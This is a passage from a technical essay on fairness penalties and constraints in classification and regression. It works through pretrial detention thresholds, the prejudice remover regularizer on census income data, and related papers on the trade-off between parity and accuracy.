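Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the model overstates their risk, and parity reduces welfare by less than the table shows. Two years is also longer than most people wait for trial, so detention would prevent only some of the crimes counted here.

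The gaps in detention do not by themselves show that a rule holds one group to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more high-risk people. Applying the same cut-off to both led to more detentions and a higher false positive rate in that population.

Using a single cut-off does not prove that a rule is fair either. In another of their examples, 20% of defendants of each race would reoffend, and an official detains everyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores White defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Yet the official detains only Black defendants, those scored at 40%. Everything that follows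 assumes that p is based on equally good use of the evidence for both groups.

### From λ to two thresholds

Suppose the county now subtracts λ times the absolute gap in detention rates from u(d). Write π_B and π_W for the shares of defendants who are Black and White. While the Black detention rate is higher, each further Black detainee widens the gap and each further White detainee narrows it. Counting these effects, a Black detainee adds p − c − λ/π_B to the objective and a White detainee adds p − c + λ/π_W. The best cut-offs are therefore

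t_B = c + λ/π_B and t_W = c − λ/π_W

and the distance between them is λ/(π_B π_W). The penalty works like a deduction from every Black defendant's risk score and an addition to every White defendant's, followed by a single cut-off at c. The adjustment is larger for the smaller group because one person makes up more of it. Weighted by group size, the average cut-off stays at c. Once the two detention rates meet, raising λ further changes nothing.

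The detention rates in Broward County imply that about 55% of the defendants were Black. With that mix, each 0.01 increase in λ moves the cut-offs about four percentage points further apart.

The formula can also be used to infer c and λ from a pair of cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate parity with invented cut-offs of 20% for Black defendants and 10% for White ones. In a county with Broward's mix of defendants, these cut-offs are optimal under the penalty when c is about 0.155 and λ is about 0.025. At that λ, narrowing the gap by one percentage point is worth as much as preventing one violent crime for every 4,000 defendants.

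With a smooth spread of risk, the first steps towards parity barely change the number of crimes prevented, because the county releases Black defendants just above c and detains White defendants just below it. Later swaps involve people further from c, so each one reduces the number of crimes prevented by more. If risk were spread evenly around the cut-offs, closing half the gap would raise violent crime by a little over 2%, a quarter of the 9% rise from closing all of it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report results only for full parity, so a county willing to accept half the gap might face a much less severe trade-off than their table shows.

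A penalty on the gap in false positive rates also gives two thresholds, but the adjustment varies with the defendant's risk. The deduction for a Black defendant is proportional to 1 − p, the chance that they would be harmless, because only harmless detainees count as false positives.

If the court may not use race at all, it can still respond to a penalty. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, show that the best rule then has a threshold that varies from person to person. In the detention example it is

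c + λ(q − π_B)/(π_B π_W)

where q is the probability that a defendant with this record is Black. When the record reveals race perfectly, q is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the two cut-offs above. Otherwise the threshold rises for anyone whose record is more common among Black defendants, including White defendants with such records, and falls for Black defendants whose records look typically White. The court no longer treats people differently because of their race, but the adjustment reaches its target less precisely. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, set out the formulas for demographic parity and equal true positive rates, each with and without access to the protected trait. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the analysis to several traits at once, and the best rules are still corrections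 to the threshold.

### How large λ needs to be

A developer who only wants accurate predictions has c = ½. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, define the "λ-fair classifier" as the rule that minimises the error rate plus λ times the signed gap. Call the two groups 1 and 0, and define the gap as group 1's rate minus group 0's. The classifier predicts Y = 1 when p reaches these thresholds:

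| Gap in | Threshold for group 1 | Threshold for group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive predictions | ½ + λ/(2π₁) | ½ − λ/(2π₀) |
| True positive rate | 1/(2 − λ/π₁₁) | 1/(2 + λ/π₁₀) |

Here π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and π₁₁ and π₁₀ are the shares who have Y = 1 and belong to group 1 and group 0, respectively. The extra factor of 2 appears because changing a prediction from 0 to 1 changes the expected error rate by 1 − 2p, which is twice the distance from p to ½.

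Sharma and colleagues also show the largest λ worth using. If group 1 starts with the higher rate of positive predictions, values from 0 to the larger group's share of the population trace the whole frontier for demographic parity, including exact parity. For true positive rates, the upper limit is the larger of π₁₁ and π₁₀. The limit for demographic parity is higher than necessary. With groups of 55% and 45% it is 0.55, but the smaller group's threshold has already reached 0 or 1 at λ = 0.45. The rule then selects everyone in the initially disadvantaged group or nobody in the other, so the gap must have closed by that point.

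If the gap initially favours group 0, λ must be negative. Sharma and colleagues penalise a signed gap, so they stop the search once the gap reaches their target, before the rule goes past parity.

### A price or a limit

A county could put a weight λ on the gap or set a limit on it, and the two often lead to the same rule. If a rule is best at some λ and leaves a gap of 0.05, no other rule with a gap of 0.05 or less has higher welfare, because such a rule would also have scored higher at λ. So every rule that is best under a penalty is also best under some limit.

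The reverse holds provided that the frontier has no dents. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017 preprint) connects the two problems through Lagrange multipliers, the rates at which welfare rises as limits loosen. Setting λ equal to the limit's multiplier puts the constrained optimum among the best penalised rules. A limit on the absolute gap is two limits, one for each direction, and λ is the difference between their multipliers. If the gap is already within the limit, both multipliers are zero and the limit leaves the rule unchanged, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) confirms.

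"Among the best" matters here because a penalty can leave several rules tied. For the clinic with 100 places, a limit of 0.10 on the gap leads to the 55/45 split, with a multiplier of 300. But at λ = 300, every split from 60/40 to 50/50 ties for best, so no absolute penalty makes 55/45 the only best choice. The clinic would have to add a tie-breaking rule, which amounts to setting the limit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that risk varies smoothly, with no group of people at exactly the same level. Each swap towards parity then loses slightly more than the one before, so each gap on the way to parity has its own λ.

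Dents appear when the decision maker can choose only among a few rules. Suppose the clinic has three options:

| Option | Welfare | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1000 | 0.40 |
| Intermediate | 940 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 920 | 0 |

The intermediate option is the best under a limit of 0.20. No penalty weight λ makes it the best, because it is better than the efficient option only when λ exceeds 300 and better than the equal option only when λ is below 100.

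Randomising removes the dent. If the clinic tosses a coin for each person and applies the efficient rule on heads and the equal rule on tails, the expected gap is 0.20 and expected welfare is 960, which is better than the intermediate option. Mixing the two rules in other proportions reaches every other point on the straight line between them. Menon and Williamson prove that the frontier has no dents once such rules are allowed, and that a linear program can find the constrained optimum when there are finitely many types of people. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) turns this into a training method. The method solves a series of ordinary classification problems that weight errors differently, and produces a randomised classifier with the lowest error among those that meet the constraint.

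COMPAS has only ten scores, so a county that wanted an exact detention rate would have to choose by lot which defendants with the borderline score to detain. This is harmless in a simulation, but few judges would want to justify detaining a real defendant this way.

A weight and a limit that give the same rule today can diverge when the population changes, because a weight sets how much welfare the clinic will give up for a given reduction in the gap, whereas a limit caps the gap however much welfare is lost. At λ = 350, the clinic chooses the even split. If the 60 people in group B who would have gained 4 would gain only 2 next year, each of the last ten moves towards parity would lower welfare by 8 and reduce the penalty by only 7, so the clinic would stop at 60/40. A clinic with a limit of zero would still go to 50/50, losing 100 units of welfare instead of the 80 it loses today.

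### Should parity have a price?

Some people think that parity between races is a right, and that a government should not ask how many crimes it would have to accept to respect it. On this view, the government should impose parity as a constraint rather than give disparity a weight of any size. A county that sets λ = 0.025 is willing to detain Black defendants at a higher rate whenever doing so prevents enough crime. A constraint does not allow that trade. It also gives a defendant a definite violation to challenge in court, whereas nobody can easily show that a county has failed to weigh disparity at 0.025 as it promised.

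The usual reply is that any limit above zero still implies a value for parity in units of welfare. A county that allows a gap of five percentage points could have chosen four, and the multiplier measures the welfare it would have lost by doing so. By stopping at five, the county has acted as though removing another point were worth less than that loss. A limit of zero implies only a minimum value. A clinic that insists on exact parity acts as though parity were worth at least 300 units of welfare per unit of gap, and would make the same choice if it valued parity infinitely.

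I think the reply is right about limits that trade parity against safety, but some limits above zero are meant to allow for noise in the data. Among 1,000 defendants with Broward's racial mix and a detention rate of 30%, the gap in detention rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, even if the underlying rates were equal. A county that believes in exact parity could therefore reasonably investigate only gaps above six points, and it would be a mistake to infer from that limit how much safety the county would trade for parity.

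People who call parity a right can still disagree about which kind of parity they mean. If the cut-off is 10% for White defendants and 20% for Black defendants, a White defendant with a 15% risk is jailed while a Black defendant with the same risk is released. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cut-off also satisfies a principle of equality, since it holds everyone to the same standard regardless of race. Anyone who regards that principle as an absolute right has to reject every λ above zero. Choosing a constraint over a penalty does not settle this disagreement about what equality requires. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention ways to reduce the conflict, such as supervising defendants in the community instead of detaining them.

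### When parity means rejecting the strongest candidates

Every rule so far has acted on the people with the highest p, but this depends on which disparity is penalised. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended its tool by appealing to equal predictive value, which requires that the same share of the people flagged in each group reoffend. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derived the best rules under this condition and found that they can select the people with the lowest p in a group instead.

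In one example, a bank gains 7 on a loan that is repaid and loses 3 on a default, so without any constraint it lends to everyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 30%. Equal predictive value requires borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate. When the groups are the same size, the bank meets this requirement with an ordinary cut-off for each group, and the cut-off is stricter for the group with lower repayment rates. When the group with higher repayment rates is only a tenth as large as the other, the bank does best with a common repayment rate of 56%. That is below the smaller group's average, so the group's repayment rate would be too high even if the bank lent to everyone in it. To lower the rate while still making as many loans as possible, the bank rejects the group's most reliable applicants.

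The bank could instead raise the repayment rate in the larger group, but it would lose many more profitable loans there. Under a penalty with a modest λ, it could keep some of the gap and avoid the choice. The reversal happens only when the required predictive value is below a group's average risk. That is unlikely in Broward County, because the county would detain only the riskiest 30%.

Baumann and colleagues also consider a stricter condition that requires equal outcomes among the people rejected as well. In every group but one, the best rule then accepts some people with a lower p than others it rejects.

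*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends these results from exact parity to the whole frontier. Its measures of disparity can include how a decision affects people, such as a medical treatment that may help patients who have a disease and harm those who do not. It also allows for principles other than equality, such as giving priority to the worst-off group. In all these cases, every rule on the frontier consists of one threshold per group, but some thresholds are upper limits.

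A person's contribution to the decision maker's goal and their contribution to the group average that determines the disparity are both straight-line functions of p. Whatever weight the penalty gives the disparity, the sum of the two is also a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. The best rule therefore acts on everyone on one side of the crossing. These are the people with a high p if the line slopes upwards, and the people with a low p if the disparity term is strong enough to tilt it downwards. For demographic parity, the disparity term is the same for everyone in a group, so it shifts the line without changing its slope, and the rule always acts on the people with a high p.

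### Estimating the best possible frontier

Because each rule on the frontier is a set of thresholds, Wilms and Heitz can find the frontier by brute force. They try every combination of thresholds on a fine grid, as both upper and lower limits, and discard any rule if another does better on one objective and no worse on the other. With 1,000 thresholds for each of two groups, the search covers four million rules. It requires only the distribution of p within each group, which is easier to estimate accurately than each person's p.

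Wilms and Heitz suggest using the result in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether an organisation could have met its goal with less inequality. A system well inside the frontier leaves room for improvement in principle. But the frontier includes rules that openly use the protected trait, which the law may forbid. A fair test of a lender's or court's system would compare it with the best lawful rule, which may also be some way inside the frontier.

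Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier from "soft labels", which give each person's probability that Y = 1 instead of a yes or no. They use part of the data to estimate the group shares, which give the thresholds at each λ, and the rest to estimate the error rate and the gap. To reach a particular gap, they try the λ in the middle of the useful range, then repeatedly halve the range according to whether the gap is still too wide.

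Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with four existing methods on synthetic data, images labelled by many people, and census data on income. At each level of disparity, their estimate generally had a lower error rate than the methods that train or adjust classifiers. The exception was MIFPO, an optimisation method whose curve for demographic parity was almost always lower than theirs. They attribute this to MIFPO's use of a proxy that can overstate the accuracy any real rule could achieve.

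For the census data, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the curve shows the best trade-off available to someone who trusts those probabilities. A better model of income could give a better one. Similarly, in Broward County, errors in the risk model and in the arrest records behind it would carry over to any estimate of the frontier. The mathematical guarantees also cover only values of λ fixed in advance, but the halving search chooses λ from the data.

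### Blocking accounts

In *Yielding Fairness* (2026), Tavory, Bar and colleagues at Meta apply the same mathematics to blocking accounts instead of detaining people. A company has to pass or block each account, which may bring in value and cause losses. If the company limits how much value it is willing to block, it prevents the most loss by blocking the accounts with the least expected value per unit of expected loss. Two equally harmful accounts can then be treated differently because one earns the company more.

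Tavory and colleagues count an objection whenever this rule blocks an account that a rule based on harm, or on harm minus value, would pass within the same limit. Their disparity is the difference between groups in the rate of objections. In its simplest form, the penalised rule blocks an account when

b − μa − κq > 0

where b is the expected loss, a the expected value, μ the price of blocking a unit of value, and q is 1 if the account has grounds for an objection and 0 otherwise. The charge κ is ν/π₁ for group 1 and −ν/π₀ for group 0, with ν as the weight on the gap. These are the same adjustments as λ/π_B and −λ/π_W in the detention example, except that they apply only to accounts with grounds for an objection. As with the clinic, the company may have to decide ties by lot.

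A company that also insists on preventing at least a set amount of loss may find that no rule achieves exact parity. If so, a limit of zero on the disparity between groups cannot be met, but a penalty on the disparity still gives the best compromise available.

Tavory and colleagues tested the rule on public data, mostly about insurance and credit, rather than on Meta's own accounts. They compared charges that differ by group with a single charge on every objection, and required both to keep 95% of the loss prevention on the data used to choose the charges. Across ten data sources, the group-specific charges closed an average of about 9 percentage points more of the original gap, but the results ranged from 88 points worse to 54 points better, and the average was not statistically significant (p = 0.60). In theory, charges that can differ by group should never do worse than a single charge,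 but the company has to estimate the values, the losses and the charges from limited data, and errors in those estimates can cancel the gain from letting the charges differ.

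## Income classification: the prejudice remover and its successors

In the detention example, the county already had a risk estimate for each defendant, and the penalty only moved the cut-offs. A developer can instead train the model with the penalty, which changes the estimates themselves. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues proposed an early penalty of this kind, which other researchers are still extending. They tested it on 16,281 records from Adult, a US census dataset that many fairness researchers use as a benchmark. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected trait is sex. Nobody gains or loses anything from these predictions, so accuracy stands in for welfare.

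### Deleting sex from the data

About a third of the people in the data are women. Roughly 30% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points.

Deleting sex from a classifier's inputs, the obvious remedy, may not stop it from discriminating by sex. Kamishima and colleagues report that Calders and Verwer tried this with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence about income. With sex among the features, the shares of men and women it labelled as high earners differed by 0.34. Without sex, they still differed by 0.28, well above the 0.19 difference in the data.

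Deleting the sensitive feature fails because other features carry the same information. The relationship column in the Adult dataset, for example, includes the entries "husband" and "wife". Kamishima and colleagues call this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

The reason the classifier widened the gap is less clear. Kamishima and colleagues attribute it to the general tendency of classifiers to fit simple patterns and miss rare cases, such as high-earning women (about 4% of the records). But their own results suggest that the problem lies with naive Bayes in particular. Logistic regression on the same data had a gap of 0.189 with sex and 0.184 without it, almost the same as the gap in the data. Naive Bayes probably exaggerates the gap because it counts marital status, relationship status and sex as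 three separate pieces of evidence, although they largely overlap. Whichever explanation is right, deleting sex did very little to reduce the gap.

### Mutual information

A penalty needs a number for how strongly the predictions depend on sex. Kamishima and colleagues chose mutual information, which for a prediction Y and a trait S is

I(Y; S) = Σ P(y, s) ln [P(y, s) / (P(y)P(s))]

The sum runs over every combination of prediction and trait. Each term compares how common a combination is with how common it would be if the two were unrelated. In Adult, about 23.7% of people have a high income and two thirds are men, so high-earning men would make up 15.8% of the records if income and sex were unrelated. They make up 20%, which contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.158), or about 0.047. The other three combinations bring the total to about 0.024. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables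 are independent. A classifier that labelled every man a high earner and every woman a low earner would score 0.64.

When the gap D is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to its square:

I(Y; S) ≈ π_m π_w D² / (2p(1 − p))

where π_m and π_w are the shares of men and women and p is the overall share of high earners. For Adult this gives 0.022, close to the exact figure. The penalty therefore behaves like the squared penalty in the clinic example, which narrowed the gap but never quite closed it.

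### The penalty inside logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each of a person's features by a weight, adds the results to get a score t, and turns the score into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Kamishima and colleagues fit one set of weights for men and another for women, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical records can get different predictions.

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the highest log-likelihood L, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened. To add mutual information to this, the researchers need the share of men and women that the model labels as high earners. Those shares jump whenever someone crosses the cut-off, which makes them awkward to optimise. The researchers use averages of the predicted probabilities instead, writing P̂(y | s) for the average within one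 sex and P̂(y) for the average over everyone. The penalty is then

R = Σ_i Σ_y P(y | x_i, s_i) ln [P̂(y | s_i) / P̂(y)]

This is the mutual information multiplied by the number of people. The full objective is

minimise −L + ηR + ½‖w‖²

Here η is the fairness weight, which has the same role as λ elsewhere, and the last term keeps the weights w small to prevent overfitting. (The final formula in the paper lacks the minus sign before the log-likelihood. Taken literally, it would reward the worst possible fit.)

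Differentiating R shows that a slight rise in one person's predicted probability changes R in proportion to the log-odds of their group's average prediction minus the log-odds of the overall average. If the average predictions match the data, this difference is 0.32 for men and −0.92 for women. The penalty therefore adds 0.32η to the training loss per unit of predicted probability for each man and subtracts 0.92η for each woman, and both amounts shrink as the two groups' averages approach each other. The penalty in the detention example adjusted defendants' risk scores in much the same way.

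L and R are both sums of logarithms, so η has no units. This makes it tidier than most fairness weights, but it would hardly help an employer or regulator choose between η = 5 and η = 15.

### Accuracy and the gap on the census data

Kamishima and colleagues divided the records into five parts and tested on each part a model trained on the other four. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
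|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.826 | 0.267 |
| Calders and Verwer's adjusted naive Bayes | 0.813 | −0.002 |

Because 70% of the men and 89% of the women have low incomes, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time and has no gap. Losing eight points of accuracy to cut the gap from 0.184 to 0.010 is therefore a worse trade than it may look. The model at η = 5 keeps about nine tenths of ordinary logistic regression's accuracy gain over this baseline, the model at η = 15 keeps a little under half, and the model at η = 30 keeps less than a tenth.

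Kamishima and colleagues also divided the information that the predictions contain about sex by the information they contain about income. This ratio fell from 0.20 for ordinary logistic regression to 0.16 at η = 15, then rose to 0.39 at η = 30, where the penalty had removed a larger share of the information about income than of the information about sex.

Calders and Verwer's method was more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15 and η = 30 and had a smaller gap. It fits a separate naive Bayes model for each sex, then adjusts the assumed shares of high earners among men and women until the gap in predictions almost disappears. The adjustment adds one constant to every man's log-odds and another to every woman's, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that the best rules under demographic parity have this form.

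The prejudice remover could have produced such a rule too, because each sex has its own constant term. Shifting the two constants would have narrowed the gap without changing the ranking of people within each sex. The collapse at η = 30 therefore probably happened because the optimiser failed to find good weights, not because parity requires it. The log-likelihood is easy to maximise because improving it step by step leads to the best value. Once R is added, the objective has local minima, where every small change makes things worse even though better weights exist further away. Kamishima and colleagues report that their method sometimes got stuck in them. Convex penalties, used for regression in the next section, avoid this problem.

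### What the method learned on synthetic data

To show what the penalty does to the weights, Kamishima and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups. Each person's first feature is a number ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second is ε − 1 in group 0 and ε + 1 in group 1. A person belongs to the positive class if the two features add up to at least zero, which is true of about 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1.

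Without the penalty, both features got a weight of about 11. At η = 150, the weights on the first feature, the second feature and the constant were 55.3, −53.0 and −53.6 in group 0, and 56.1, −54.1 and 53.6 in group 1. The scores were therefore

Group 0: 55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6

Group 1: 56.1ε − 54.1(ε + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0ε − 0.5

The shift between the groups has cancelled out. The model now accepts anyone with ε above about 0.26 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1, which is about 40% of each group, with about 81% accuracy.

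Kamishima and colleagues note that the weights on the second feature are slightly smaller in size than those on the first, and conclude that their method tries to ignore features that depend on the group. But the model uses the second feature heavily, with a weight of −53. The final scores depend on ε alone, as if the model had used only the first feature, because the constant cancels the group difference.

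The individual weights mean little here because, within a group, the second feature is the first plus or minus 1, so many different weights give the same scores. Weights of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4 would also give 2.3ε − 0.6 in group 0. They would do much better on the method's objective, because the term that keeps weights small would be about 1.4 instead of about 4,400 (assuming the researchers left its strength at 1, as in the census experiment). So the search seems to have stopped far from the minimum here as well.

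Kamishima and colleagues argue from this example that, in credit scoring, Calders and Verwer's method would raise the scores of everyone in a disadvantaged group equally, while theirs would take account of each person's ability to repay. But if the aim is demographic parity and the lender may use group membership, an equal adjustment is best, as it was for the detention cut-offs.

Their other point, that parity requires giving up less accuracy when some strong predictors are unrelated to the group, has better support. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, simulated 1,000 people with three yes-or-no features and penalised the correlation between predictions and estimated group membership. As they varied the penalty, the error rate ranged from about 0.10 to 0.30 when the most predictive feature depended on the group, but only from about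 0.18 to 0.25 when that feature was independent of the group.

### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

The prejudice remover penalises differences in average probability, but an employer or lender makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a probability of 0.3, half the women 0.6 and the other half 0. Both groups average 0.3, so the penalty R is zero. But a cut-off of ½ selects half the women and none of the men.

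A surrogate loss is a smooth stand-in for yes-or-no decisions. In November 2026, Song and colleagues worked out when minimising a pair of surrogates, one for errors and one for a fairness penalty, leads to the same decisions as minimising the original yes-or-no objective, given unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. They call such a pair consistent. For convex surrogates that combine into a strictly convex objective, they prove that consistency depends only on the surrogates' slopes at a score of zero, where the decision switches. At that score, the smooth error and fairness terms have to trade off at the same rate as errors and disparity do in the original objective.

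Fair logistic regression, a method by Zafar and co-authors, passes this test. It adds λ(a − π)t to the loss for each person, where t is the person's score, a is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and π is group 1's share of the population. For people with a given record, let p be the probability that Y = 1 and q the probability that they belong to group 1. Their average loss is then

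log(1 + e^t) − St, where S = p − λ(q − π)

The loss is lowest when σ(t) = S. The model therefore outputs yes when S exceeds ½, that is, when p exceeds ½ + λ(q − π). Menon and Williamson derived the same person-by-person threshold, with λ on a different scale.

It works only while S lies between 0 and 1, because no score gives a probability outside that range. Take people with p = 0.2 and q = 0.9 when the groups are equal in size. Their S is 0.2 − 0.4λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.5. Beyond that point, lowering their score always reduces the loss, so the loss has no minimum. The largest λ that can be used for everybody therefore depends on the person with the most extreme combination of p and q. In Song and colleagues' simulation this limit was 1.1808, and it was above zero only because they excluded extreme values of the features. They trained models with various values of λ and compared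 the decisions with the best rule for λ = 0.6. The decisions fell only slightly short of that rule for λ up to the limit, but the shortfall rose steeply beyond it.

Below the limit, the shortfall in the original objective is at most the square root of half the shortfall in the smooth one. If training ends within 0.02 of the lowest possible smooth loss, the decisions are within 0.1 of the best achievable value of the original objective.

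These results apply to fairness terms that add up person by person. They don't cover the prejudice remover, because its penalty is mutual information, which depends on group averages.

### Gaps that reopen on new data

A model can also have a small gap between groups on its training data and a larger one on new data. The risk is greatest when one group is small, because the model can fit chance patterns in that group's training data.

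Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, derive upper limits on the gap for new data. PAC-Bayes theory starts from a set of classifiers and a probability for each, chosen before seeing the data. Training changes these probabilities, and a quantity written KL measures how far. The new limits improve on one by Oneto and co-authors, which is easier to read. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap on new data is no larger than the gap on the training data plus, for each group g with m_g people,

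√[(KL + ln(4√m_g / δ)) / (2m_g)]

With δ = 0.05, the two allowances add up to about 0.03 for men and women in Adult, even if training has changed nothing (KL = 0). A set of German credit records covers only 1,000 people, 15% of them in the younger group. If the lender trains on 80% of the records, the allowances add up to about 0.24, so a gap of zero on the training data would guarantee very little.

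Researchers usually calculate such limits after training. Bastian and colleagues train on them instead, minimising

(1 − λ) × (limit on the error rate) + λ × (limit on the gap)

The resulting model comes with its own certificate. For Adult, Bastian and colleagues certify a fixed classifier with an error rate of at most 21.5% and a gap between men and women of at most 5.3 percentage points. Predicting a low income for everyone has an error rate of 24% and no gap. On COMPAS data with race as the protected trait, the certificate is much weaker, with an error rate of up to 40% and a gap of up to 27 points. A randomised version limits the gap to 11.5 points, but its certified error rate is 52.6%, which is worse than random guessing. These results are partly due to Bastian and colleagues' choice to report the model with the lowest limit on the gap, regardless of its accuracy.

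They prefer fixed classifiers because averages over random ones can mislead. In their example, one classifier accepts everyone in group A and nobody in B, and another does the opposite. Choosing between them by a coin toss gives an expected gap in acceptance rates of zero, although each classifier has the largest gap possible. This is a problem if a lender tosses the coin once and keeps the result, because one group then gets all the loans. If the lender tosses it for every applicant, both groups are accepted at the same rate.

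### Meeting a fixed limit

A developer who has to keep the gap below 0.05 can't tell in advance which weight will achieve that. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* builds the limit into a neural network instead. An extra final layer replaces the scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores that meets the limit.

Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the limit on the gap between them is 0.05. If "closest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the layer subtracts 0.075 from every score in the first group and adds 0.075 to every score in the second. If the first group were three times as large, its scores would fall by about 0.04 and the second group's would rise by about 0.11, so the smaller group would move further, as it does with the detention cut-offs.

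A developer could make the same correction after ordinary training, but the layer lets the rest of the network adapt to the correction during training. The researchers also prove that the layer doesn't destabilise training, because with squared changes it never magnifies the signals the network learns from.

If a lender scores only a few applicants at a time, forcing each batch to meet the limit would distort their scores for no good reason. For this case, the researchers return to a penalty. The developer chooses the limit, and the software sets the penalty's weight, λ, raising it after a batch that exceeds the limit and lowering it after one that stays within it. Over many batches, the average gap within batches settles at or below the limit, but this carries over to the overall gap only if the mix of groups stays stable.

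The guarantee covers average scores, not yes-or-no decisions. In the example where the men score 0.3 and the women score 0.6 or 0, the layer would leave every score unchanged.

### More than two groups

Comparing men with women and then White people with everyone else can miss a disadvantage that affects, say, women who are not White. With many overlapping groups, the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. Mutual information needs only one formula for any number of groups and outcomes. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, uses this property to extend the prejudice remover. It replaces the prediction in the formula with whatever should be independent of the group. To equalise true positive rates, for example, it calculates mutual information only among people with Y = 1.

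One experiment used a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, with eight groups defined by sex, race and whether the person lives in a family. Bringing every pair of groups within 0.2 of each other took a penalty weight of about 0.16 for the rate of positive predictions, but about 13 for the true positive rate. A weight that works for one kind of parity can therefore be about 80 times too small for another, even with the same model and data. The target of 0.2 is lenient, since the original gap of 0.19 between men and women would meet it.

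Results for true positive rates were weaker among people who are not White. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so once Monnier and colleagues divide them into eight groups, some groups have too few members for reliable estimates. The method estimates these rates from small batches during training, so each batch needs enough people from every group.

Monnier and colleagues also compared their method, MIFair, with one that directly penalises each group's distance from the overall rate of positive predictions, this time using 20 groups. Without a penalty, these distances added up to 1.10. At half the maximum weight, MIFair had an accuracy of 0.834 and a total distance of 0.61, while the other method had 0.760 and 0.02. At nine tenths of the maximum, MIFair had 0.788 and 0.19, while the other method had 0.602 and 0.08. They emphasise that MIFair was more accurate,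 but it also left more disparity at each weight, so the comparison doesn't settle which method offers the better trade-off. It does show that these weights were too high for the other method to be useful, because predicting a low income for everyone would have been at least as accurate and would have had no disparity.

### Penalties on COMPAS data

Lenders and courts often lack data on race, or may not use it. Lin and Booth therefore estimate each person's group from other features, remove from the features whatever this estimate predicts, and then train a logistic regression with a penalty on the link between predictions and estimated group. They tested it on 11,750 COMPAS records, with reoffending as the outcome and race reduced to two groups. These are averages over five random divisions of the data:

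| Method | Accuracy | Gap in equalised odds | Gap in demographic parity, or proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Constrained model that uses recorded race | 0.674 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| Model without the features related to race | 0.595 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Lin and Booth, λ = 0.3 | 0.678 | 0.130 | 0.132 |

The gap in equalised odds is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The penalised model nearly halves it and loses only 0.003 in accuracy, less than the variation between the five runs. The last column is harder to interpret, because for their own method Lin and Booth use a proxy calculated from the estimated groups.

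The model without access to race has a smaller gap (0.130) than the one that uses it (0.154), which is surprising, especially as its estimate of race is poor. Given one person from each group, the estimate ranks them correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the gaps may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the standard deviation of the larger gap (0.032). Lin and Booth also changed the features when they added the penalty, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the penalty.

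The third row shows the result of dropping the features related to race, which takes deletion further than Calders and Verwer did. Accuracy fell by almost nine points, and the gap in demographic parity was no smaller than in the model with no fairness measure.

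## Regression on six datasets: measuring the price of fairness

Whether someone has a high income is a yes-or-no outcome, but many models predict a number, such as the length of a prison sentence or the rate of violent crime in a town. Equalised odds is hard to apply to these models because it compares people who had the same outcome, and on a continuous scale there may be no two people with exactly the same one. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) compares people with similar outcomes instead. It also defines a measure of how much accuracy a model loses as its disparity falls, and estimates it on six datasets.

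### Squaring before or after averaging

Berk and colleagues build their penalties from cross pairs, each consisting of one person from each group. A pair has more weight when the two people's actual outcomes are closer. For continuous outcomes, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the weight is

d = e^(−(y_i − y_j)²)

Two people with the same outcome have a weight of 1, and two people whose outcomes are one standard deviation apart have a weight of 0.37. For yes-or-no outcomes, the weight is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 if they don't. Let f be the model's prediction (in logistic regression, the score before the model turns it into a probability). The two main penalties are

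Individual penalty = average of d(f_i − f_j)²

Group penalty = (average of d(f_i − f_j))²

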